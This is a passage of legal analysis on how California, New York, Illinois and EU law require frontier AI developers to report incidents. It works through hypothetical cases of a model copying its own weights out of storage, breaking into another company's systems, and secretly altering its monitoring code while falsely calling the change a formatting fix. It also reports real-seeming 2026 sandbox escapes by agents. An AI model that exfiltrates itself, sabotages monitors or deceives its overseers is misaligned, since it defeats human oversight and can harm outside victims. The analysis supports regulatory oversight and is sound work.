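Some readers may have missed this trigger because Hochul's December 2025 memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination. The enacted text includes both triggers, as does the state's web page, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

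A bare suspicion does not start the reporting period, and neither do facts that the developer would have found if it had looked harder. This gives a company some reason not to look. Not looking is risky for large developers, however, because they must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and failing to follow it is a separate violation.

Whose knowledge counts is harder to determine. The act refers to facts that "the frontier developer" learns, and a company normally learns things through its employees. OpenAI had this problem in 2026, when one team knew about the agents' message board and another did not. New York could argue that facts known to separate teams count together. A company would answer that nobody can form a reasonable belief from evidence that no single person has seen in full.

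### Suspicion on 1 March, confirmation on 10 March

Suppose that in a variant of case D, staff suspect deception at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 and confirm it at 09:00 on Wednesday 10 March. The New York reporting deadline depends on what they knew between those times.

| What staff know | The 72 hours start | Report due by 09:00 on |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 March they have the altered monitoring code and a note in which the model falsely called the change a formatting fix | 1 March | Thursday 4 March |
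| On 1 March they know only that a monitor has stopped working; at 09:00 on 5 March they find the false note | 5 March | Monday 8 March |
| They have only the silent monitor, which a bug could explain, until the investigation ends | 10 March | Saturday 13 March |

A developer that has the false note on 1 March but waits for confirmation will be six days past New York's deadline when the confirmation comes. It could still file on time in California, where it has until 16 March, or until 25 March if it can persuade a court that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it.

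The developer might object that on 1 March it had evidence of deception but not of increased catastrophic risk, and that a reasonable belief must cover every element of the definition. This objection is fair if nobody yet knows what the model can do, but weaker if a large developer has already assessed the model's dangerous capabilities, because three days should usually be enough to compare the tampering with that assessment.

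Filing early has little downside, because the New York form covers the same four items as California's and the developer may amend its report when it learns more. It could use the 10 March amendment to add its findings or to explain that the tampering turned out to be a bug.

A developer that doesn't report a suspected incident and later proves that there was none may not have broken any rule. The duty is to report "any critical safety incident", and the reasonable-belief wording sets when the report is due. But the developer has to decide within 72 hours whether to report, and if there was an incident, any report after that is late.

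The trigger may also help keep precautionary reports confidential. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law in terms much like California's, which leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a report of something that turns out not to be an incident. A developer in New York can at least argue that it filed because the act required it to decide based on a reasonable belief.

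### The 24-hour rule

New York, like California, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts someone in imminent danger. Suppose that at noon on 2 March the developer in case D finds that the unmonitored model has altered software that a hospital uses to set drug doses. The developer must warn the police or another appropriate authority by noon on 3 March. If it already had the false note on 1 March, it must also report to the state by 09:00 on 4 March. According to Infobae's account of the state's web page, the emergency notice does not replace the ordinary report. California's statute is unclear on this point.

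The rule has the same gap as California's, so it may not apply to an escaped copy that is about to injure its first victim.

### The new office and what it could clarify

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office is very new, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act lets the department charge large developers for the regime's running costs, which should make the office less dependent on the state budget. A new research centre at Binghamton University will also help the office review companies' safety frameworks, but that expertise may not help much when a report arrives at short notice about a model that hides its actions.

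Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt rules as needed to implement the act, whereas California's Cal OES can make regulations only about equivalent federal standards. DIGIT could therefore probably clarify the reasonable-belief trigger. A rule might provide that a false log entry about a safeguard is normally enough to start the 72-hour reporting period, or that the company is taken to know what any of its security staff know. DIGIT could also explain when a test counts as "designed to elicit" deception. It could not extend the 72 hours or remove an element of the definition, because the legislature set both.

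DIGIT's authority to require reports of blocked attempts, such as case A, is more doubtful. Section 1429 also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, and a blocked attempt to copy weights is useful safety information. But the section's examples, such as information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks, are more modest. A developer challenging such a rule would also point out that the 2025 bill covered the escape of model weights, according to National Law Review, and that the legislature then adopted a narrower definition. DIGIT could defend the rule but should expect a lawsuit over it.

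The legislature could settle the matter itself. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul has promised to make AI regulation a key topic of her next annual address.

DIGIT may also pass incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York exempts the reports only from its own freedom of information law, so the other states would have to be able to protect them under theirs.

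As in California, a developer may be able to comply by following a designated federal standard. The standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's reporting rules, or stricter, and the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report when it files the report. A federal scheme with no firm deadline would probably not qualify.

### Penalties and registration

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. The act does not specify whether "subsequent" means a violation after an earlier penalty or simply the second of two breaches in the same episode. Under the second reading, a company that hides case D and also ignores its own framework could face up to $4 million in penalties. Victims of an escaped agent cannot sue under the act, though they keep any claims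 they have under other laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers with a frontier model in New York have until 1 January 2027 to file a disclosure statement. They must identify their owners and name three contacts, at least one of whom has to answer official inquiries, so officials will know whom to call after an incident. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is trivial for these companies. But DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a missing company would be easy to notice.

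### Illinois

Illinois enacted a third state law, SB 315, in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, which suggests that it includes a duty to report incidents. However, New York borrowed California's definition but changed the deadline, the trigger and the territorial link. A developer that has caught an escape attempt should therefore check these points in the Illinois statute before assuming that its California report is enough.

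The law's main addition is independent audits of safety compliance, due to begin in 2028. These could uncover attempts that a company noticed but did not report. For example, an auditor checking whether a developer follows its own incident procedures might find case D in the developer's list of internal investigations and ask why nobody told the state. That depends on whether the auditor can see internal records as well as policies, and on whether the findings reach an official. An audit is much less likely to find an attempt that the company itself missed, unless the auditor can search the original logs. Even a thorough audit might not find the tampering of March 2027 until a year or more later, too late to serve as a prompt warning.

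## European Union: serious incidents and the Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report depends on harm, not on whether a model deceived its developer. For companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, it also seems to depend on whether the model's weights got out or the model attacked someone's computers. The results are nearly the reverse of California's. A signatory should report the successful copying of weights (case B), but for hidden tampering with monitoring code (case D), it probably only needs to update a document that the AI Office already holds.

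The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how this exemption applies once a model escapes its test environment. For now, this section assumes that the Act covers the model in all four cases.

### What the Act requires

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, sets no deadline in days. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms that the duty applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model. A company therefore cannot avoid it by declining to sign the Code.

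Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* sets out the list:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
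- serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are far lower than California's threshold for catastrophic risk. One seriously ill person is enough, and the definition sets no minimum value for property damage. But the harm must actually occur, so a near miss that could have killed someone is outside the definition.

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that passes through other people's decisions, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong output and gives a patient the wrong treatment. According to BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission's own examples for high-risk systems, which are covered by the same definition, include AI-driven misdiagnoses. In case B, the harm might come months after the escape. If criminals find the copied weights in June and use them to disable a hospital's equipment, and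 a patient is badly hurt as a result, the escape in March has indirectly led to serious harm and the developer has to report it. The Act does not specify how long or indirect the chain of causes can be.

The definition also has a drafting problem, because it concerns AI systems while Article 55 regulates providers of models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Read literally, the duty would cover only what goes wrong in a finished product, often one that another company sells. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) describes a serious incident as a malfunction of a general-purpose model, which is probably what the legislature meant. The mismatch is unlikely to decide any of the test cases, because in each one the developer has connected the model to tools that run commands or send data, and the combination is a system on any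 ordinary reading.

### Commitment 9 of the Code

The Act leaves the practical details to the Code. Independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

A signatory first has to look for incidents. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, running anonymous reporting channels and monitoring a model's hidden reasoning. Signatories must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. Most of these methods are meant to find harm to the public. They would help in case C (the break-in during a test), where the victim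 may notice first. They would help much less in case A (the blocked copying of weights) or case D, where the evidence is inside the company. The Code's recitals give a reason to keep good internal records. Information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of it, and in case D the model itself might overwrite it.

A complete report has nine items, seven of which belong in the initial report:

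- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safeguard that failed or that the model bypassed, and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near-miss data. This is much more than the four short items that California and New York ask for. A signatory reports to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know, so an unfinished investigation does not justify delaying a report.

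The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, suggests that the template include a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also notes that, under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

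### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadline for the initial report according to the kind of harm. The last column gives the deadlines for a developer that becomes aware of its model's involvement on 1 March 2027.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Last day in the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 March |
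| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | 6 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 11 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 16 March |

A company has ten days to report a death but only five to report a breach, possibly because a breach is often still spreading, so officials can do more with an early warning. The Code allows later reports only "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. The deadline of 6 March 2027 is a Saturday, and it is safer to assume that it does not move to Monday, because the Code counts in plain days here but in "business days" for some other documents.

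The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the breach is enough. Suppose that in case B staff know on 1 March that the weights were sent out from a machine where an agent was active, but cannot yet rule out a human thief. They know the model was involved and have good reason to suspect that it caused the breach, so the five days have probably started. If they learn only on 4 March that an agent was on that machine, the report is due on 9 March. This trigger is closer to New York's reasonable-belief standard than to California's fifteen days from discovery.

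While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. In case B, a company that files its first report on 6 March would have to send the next by 3 April. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

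Case B might never reach that point. The developer can tighten its own security and assess what the escaped model can do, but it has no obvious way to mitigate the risk from a copy it cannot find. It could argue that it has done everything possible, and the AI Office could reasonably answer that the risk remains. If the AI Office insists, the developer will have to file reports every four weeks for a long time. It must also keep its documentation for at least five years from the incident or from the date of each document, whichever is later.

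### When the weights leave and nobody is harmed

The table of deadlines names self-exfiltration, but that does not settle case B, because Commitment 9 applies only to serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the four listed harms, and a cybersecurity breach is not among them.

On the narrow reading, case B is therefore not reportable until somebody is harmed. The Code's glossary strongly supports this reading, because under it the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the same term. Under this reading, Measure 9.3 only sets the deadline for reporting an event that already qualifies as a serious incident. The five-day deadline would still apply if, for example, an attack by a model also caused serious damage to property, which the company would otherwise have fifteen days to report.

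On the broad reading, self-exfiltration is reportable in itself. Under the Code's definition, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so self-exfiltration is always a serious cybersecurity breach and a company cannot dismiss a particular case as minor. The other three deadlines correspond closely to the Act's four harms, which suggests that the drafters added the five-day deadline because they thought the list left something out. An early deadline also makes most sense for an event whose harm may not have happened yet. The recitals call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours telling the AI Office about an escaped copy of a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

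The developer could also reach the same result without stretching the definition, by treating its loss of exclusive control over the weights as serious harm to property. This argument is stronger in the EU than in California because the Act sets no minimum loss. However, the developer still has its own copy, and a court might doubt that the legislature wanted companies to report harm to themselves, though the definition does not limit whose property counts.

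The narrow reading is probably the better interpretation of the Act, because a voluntary code cannot enlarge a definition in a statute. But a signatory would be unwise to rely on that reading. It has told the Commission that it will use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, so if it did not report an event that the Code mentions by name, it would have to explain why. If it reports unnecessarily, it loses little beyond staff time and some embarrassment.

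The limited evidence from practice also favours reporting. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes four researchers' findings about DseWiki, a German site for developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, they found, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard, making 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages. Some of the agents tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. It is hard to see that this caused any of the four harms, even serious harm to property. Yet in September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report and that officials were examining it. He did not say whether the law had required the report, and OpenAI may have filed it only as a precaution.

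### Cases A, C and D

Case A is not reportable on the narrow reading, because the controls worked and nobody was harmed. On the broad reading, whether it is reportable depends on how far the model got. The Code defines self-exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by the model or by an unauthorised actor. If a network control stopped the model while it was sending the weights out, it had already accessed them, and a strict reader would expect a report by 6 March. If the storage system blocked its first request, the event is only a near miss.

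"Access" presumably means access without the developer's permission, since agents are sometimes told to load model weights as part of ordinary engineering work. Even with that limit, the Code could cover many blocked attempts. The developer in case A should check the storage logs in the first day or two, before deciding that the block has made the question irrelevant.

In case C, agents broke into another company's systems, and the Code mentions cyberattacks alongside self-exfiltration. A signatory should report by 6 March, or by 3 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the Act's definition alone, whether the intrusion is a serious incident depends on the damage. The agents may have caused serious harm to property if they deleted a customer database, but possibly none if they only looked around. If they reached personal data, the developer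 also has to consider whether the intrusion infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, appears to think that companies must report such attacks. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that OpenAI and Anthropic must always tell the Commission about an incident, and that it had received reports from them. She was speaking to journalists in Lisbon about agents that had left their sandboxes and entered other companies' services, so she was not offering a considered interpretation of Article 3(49). Still, a developer that argued it had no duty to report case C would be contradicting the stated view of the commissioner in charge.

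In case D no weights left the company and no one outside it was harmed, so the developer must file an incident report only if the tampering was itself a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code does not define "serious cybersecurity breach". Most security teams would call it a breach if an employee secretly altered monitoring software, and the Code counts AI models among insider threats. But the two examples in Measure 9.3 are much more serious than a disabled monitor, so the developer probably does not have to file a report unless the tampering allowed something worse, such as access to the stored weights.

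| Case | Incident report from a signatory | Incident report under the Act's definition alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: blocked copying of weights | Probably not, unless the model had already accessed the weights | No |
| B: successful copying of weights | Yes, on the safer reading, by 6 March | Probably not until harm follows |
| C: agents break into another company | Yes, on the safer reading, by 6 March | Only if the attack caused a listed harm |
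| D: hidden tampering with monitoring code | Probably not | No |

### Near misses and the Model Report

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. Signatories do not have to file an incident report on a near miss, but they may have to tell the AI Office about it in the Safety and Security Model Report.

A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report includes the company's justification for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. One listed example is a near miss involving the model or a similar one. The update would have to address the near miss, because it must rest on a new risk assessment that takes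 such events into account.

The measure does not make clear whether every near miss is enough. Its example includes near misses without qualification, while a parallel passage on safety frameworks mentions only those likely to indicate unacceptable risk. The sensible reading is that the near miss must weaken the company's argument. In case A, if the Model Report claimed that the model had no tendency to copy itself, the attempt contradicts that claim and the company must revise the report. If the report instead assumed that the model might try and relied on security controls to stop it, the blocked transfer is some evidence that the controls work.

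Case D should lead to an update of almost any Model Report, because companies usually rely on monitoring to justify a model's use, and here the model disabled some of it and hid this. The Code also requires every signatory to assess loss of control as a systemic risk, and mentions deception as one possible source. The deception that makes case D reportable in California therefore also matters in Europe, but as part of the risk assessment.

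This route is slower than an incident report. The company should complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time" and must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving it. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months even if nothing else requires one, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore learn of case B within five days and of case D a month or more later, even though case D may reveal more about whether the company can trust its model.

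The AI Office can learn of near misses in two other ways. If a near miss is likely to indicate unacceptable risk, the company must reassess its whole safety framework, and the AI Office receives any update to that framework. If a serious incident happens later, the report on it should include any connected near-miss data. A company that keeps poor records of blocked attempts will have trouble complying with either requirement.

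### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company can also sign individual chapters. When the Code appeared in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

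A provider outside the Code still has to report serious incidents without undue delay. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Those methods have to satisfy the Commission, which will probably compare them with the Code because it is the most detailed standard available. A non-signatory that took three weeks to report a death would struggle to justify that delay when signatories have ten days. A non-signatory has a better defence in case B, since it never accepted the Code's wording about self-exfiltration and can rely on the Act's definition.

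The Code states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that files every report on time could still be in breach if, for instance, it has done too little to find incidents. The Act grants a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised European standards, and lets providers rely on codes to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard exists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead describes the presumption as applying to companies that adhere to the Code.

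According to Arab48, models already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 have a transitional period until 2 August 2027. The provider of such a model may therefore not yet have to comply on 1 March 2027. Most frontier models will be newer by then, but a developer may still run an older one internally.

### Why Article 73 is a different route

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents under Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment or medicine. Companies looking for official guidance on serious incidents will probably come across this draft, but it states that it does not deal with the duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* repeats the point.

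Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Article 73 has no five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches or escaped weights, so a company that follows it by mistake could conclude that it has fifteen days to report case B, or no duty to report it at all. None of the test cases involves a high-risk system. If another company had built the same model into a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected women, that company might have to report under Article 73, and the model's provider under Article 55.

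Both articles use the same definition, so the draft is still a useful indication of how the Commission understands it. But the draft cannot settle the dispute about case B, which arises from a deadline that appears only in the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In serious cases, it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

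Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an information request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The figures of 7% and €35 million in some news reports are for other offences, such as using AI in prohibited ways. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code.

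On the narrow reading, a company may have had no duty to volunteer a report about case B. But if the Commission asks whether any weights have left the company's control, the company has to answer accurately.

The AI Office heard about the summer's incidents before it had any of these powers. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before making the incidents public. On 20 July, OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day. It was therefore well within the Code's five-day deadline if its awareness dates from 20 July and a private briefing can count as an initial report. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story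 about OpenAI notifying the EU of the attack under the AI Act. California's officials considered the same attack below their threshold.

The first formal requests followed in late August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other went to developers that the Commission did not name, and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. News reports often describe the requests instead as safety inquiries to more than 30 companies.

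In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen told ECO that the incident reports had not given the Commission an overall view, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

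The Code's deadlines have a weakness, because they start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore go months without owing a report. The Code does require signatories to look for incidents, but the AI Office would struggle to prove that a company should have found one sooner. It may also lack the staff to try. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

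The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found a breach or imposed a fine.

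Formal proceedings might not clarify the reporting duty even if they go ahead. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and risk assessment is a separate duty under Article 55. Both companies also told the Commission about their main incidents early, so a case for late reporting of those incidents would be weak. It might be stronger for any incident that officials first read about in the press. The Commission would also struggle to fine a company for a failure in July, before Article 101 applied, unless the failure continued into August.

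## Attempts during testing and internal use

All four test cases could involve a model that the public cannot use. The July attack on Hugging Face did involve one, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. There is reason to expect trouble inside a company first. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that internal models may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Staff also get new models earlier. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Pistillo (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

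A developer may not have to report an event involving an unreleased model, either because the law does not cover the model or because the event does not meet the definition of an incident. These two reasons are easily confused, and a developer can be right about one but wrong about the other. Even when the law requires a report, officials will normally learn of the event only if the developer notices it and files.

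### Unreleased models in California and New York

SB 53 covers models that are still in development. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so the act applies to a company once it starts the training run. A model's status depends on computing power, not on release. The act uses the word "deploy" for release when it sets out when a developer must publish a transparency report about a new model, but the incident-reporting duty does not use that word. The official report form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, which suggests that the duty is not limited to released models.

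A model that is partway through training is a harder case. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model deceives its overseers after 6 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer, because it intends to use enough computing power. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. That argument is probably wrong, because nobody could have "initiated the training of" a frontier model if a model only became one at the end. California's instruction to construe the act liberally also weighs against it.

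New York's definitions are the same, and its report form includes the same question about internal use, so the RAISE Act also covers unreleased models if they have a link to the state.

Keeping a model private therefore doesn't change what the developer must report in either state. The developer probably has to report case D (hidden tampering with monitoring code). It does not have to report case A (the blocked copying of weights) unless the model disguised the attempt, and perhaps not even then if the test was designed to elicit deception.

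### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

The position in Europe is much less clear. The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the provider charges for it. In ordinary language, a company that only tests or uses a model internally has not placed it on any market.

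Recital 97 complicates this, although recitals only explain an EU law and do not create duties on their own. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Article 3 defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. But the recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

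Pistillo argues that the rule about building a model into a system brings most internal frontier models under the Act. A model needs tools and permissions to be useful to staff, and adding them turns it into a system. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion. Pistillo still regards the question as open, and what "in the Union" requires isn't settled.

A broader argument is that a provider places a model on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo finds some support for this in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. The example presumably concerns internal processes that fall outside the recital's exemption, since otherwise the two would conflict. Pistillo also sees a problem with the argument, because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the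 market and putting it into service.

Three provisions point the other way:

- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider markets it or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

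Kwon and Casper read Articles 2(6) and 2(8) narrowly. In their view, Article 2(8) covers only work done before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. They read Article 2(6) as covering things like models built for safety research, and say a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial development cannot rely on it.

This is probably the right way to treat a model that staff already depend on. The recital's exemption for internal processes is a bigger obstacle than either article, but frontier developers may find it hard to use. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Such a company would struggle to show that the model is not essential to its products. It would have a better case for exempting a model that only sorts job applications for the legal department, though that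 use might affect the applicants' rights.

### Models that the company will release later

Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo warns against reading this to mean that the Act covers internal models. The Code's commitments extend back to the development of any model the Act covers, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's coverage.

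Kwon and Casper accept that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope. They therefore overstate its reach when they write that its incident reporting ensures that regulators hear of serious breaches even if a company never releases the model, unless the model comes under the Act in some way other than release.

A model that the company plans to release but has not yet released is an awkward case. If the company detects an attempt in March and plans to release the model in May, it may not know in March whether the model will ever reach the market. A signatory would be wise to treat the model as covered from the start, because otherwise it would have to explain in May why it had not reported a serious incident two months earlier.

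### Cases A and D in a model that is never released

If the developer in case D had staff in Dublin who used the model as a coding assistant, the Act would probably cover the model. The Code does not clearly require an incident report for hidden tampering, so the main consequence would be an update to the company's Model Report.

The AI Office probably would not have a Model Report to update. Kwon and Casper note that signatories owe one only when they place a model on the market, so for internal models officials mostly see the company's general safety framework. This accurately predicts what companies will send, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97. If the law treats the internal model as placed on the market, the provider should owe a Model Report for it. A company that has never filed one for an internal model has presumably decided that the recital does not apply,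 or has not considered the point.

If only staff in San Francisco use the model, the Act is less likely to apply. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, and Pistillo gives the example of research results that a company shares with its European staff. But that provision covers systems and the incident-reporting duty concerns models, so the developer probably has no duty to tell the AI Office about case D in that situation.

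If the attempt in case A happened during testing and the company never puts the model into use, Article 2(8) probably excludes the case altogether. The attempt could still matter for other models, because the Code lists a near miss involving a similar model as a reason to update a Model Report. A company that sells a closely related model should therefore check whether it claimed in its Model Report that such models do not try to copy themselves.

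| Law and case | Does the law cover the model? | Is an incident report due? |
|---|---|---|
| California, case A | Yes | No, unless the model disguised the attempt |
| California, case D | Yes | Probably yes |
| New York, case A | Yes, if it has a link to the state | No, unless the model disguised the attempt |
| New York, case D | Yes, if it has a link to the state | Probably yes |
| EU, case A during testing | Probably not | No |
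| EU, case D | Probably, if staff in the EU use it | Probably not |

### California's summaries of internal risk

A large frontier developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. It must do this through the same portal as incident reports, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The summaries are due even if no critical safety incident has occurred, so officials could in principle learn from them about attempts that fall short of one.

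SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain, so the developer decides most of the content. Kwon and Casper observe that a developer can leave out the evaluation data, the methods and the raw incident logs. The developer can also leave out risks below the catastrophic threshold and models trained with too little computing power. The act doesn't define "internal use", so a developer might argue that testing a model is not using it, and that the summary therefore needn't include an attempt during a test.

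Some descriptions overstate what the duty covers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, write that the assessment a company sends must include cases where a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The statute mentions circumvention only in its list of topics for the published safety framework, not in the provision on summaries.

Leaving a caught sabotage attempt out of a summary could still be legally risky in some circumstances. Suppose the developer in case D relied on monitoring when it judged the risk of internal use to be low. After 1 March it knows that the model disabled some of that monitoring and hid the fact. If its next summary repeats the old judgement without mentioning the tampering, the summary is arguably misleading. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements, public or private, about catastrophic risk or how the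 company manages it. The act's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably not excuse the omission.

The argument is weaker for case A. If the developer's controls blocked the transfer and its assessment already assumed that a model might try, the attempt does not undermine the assessment. The developer could probably omit the attempt.

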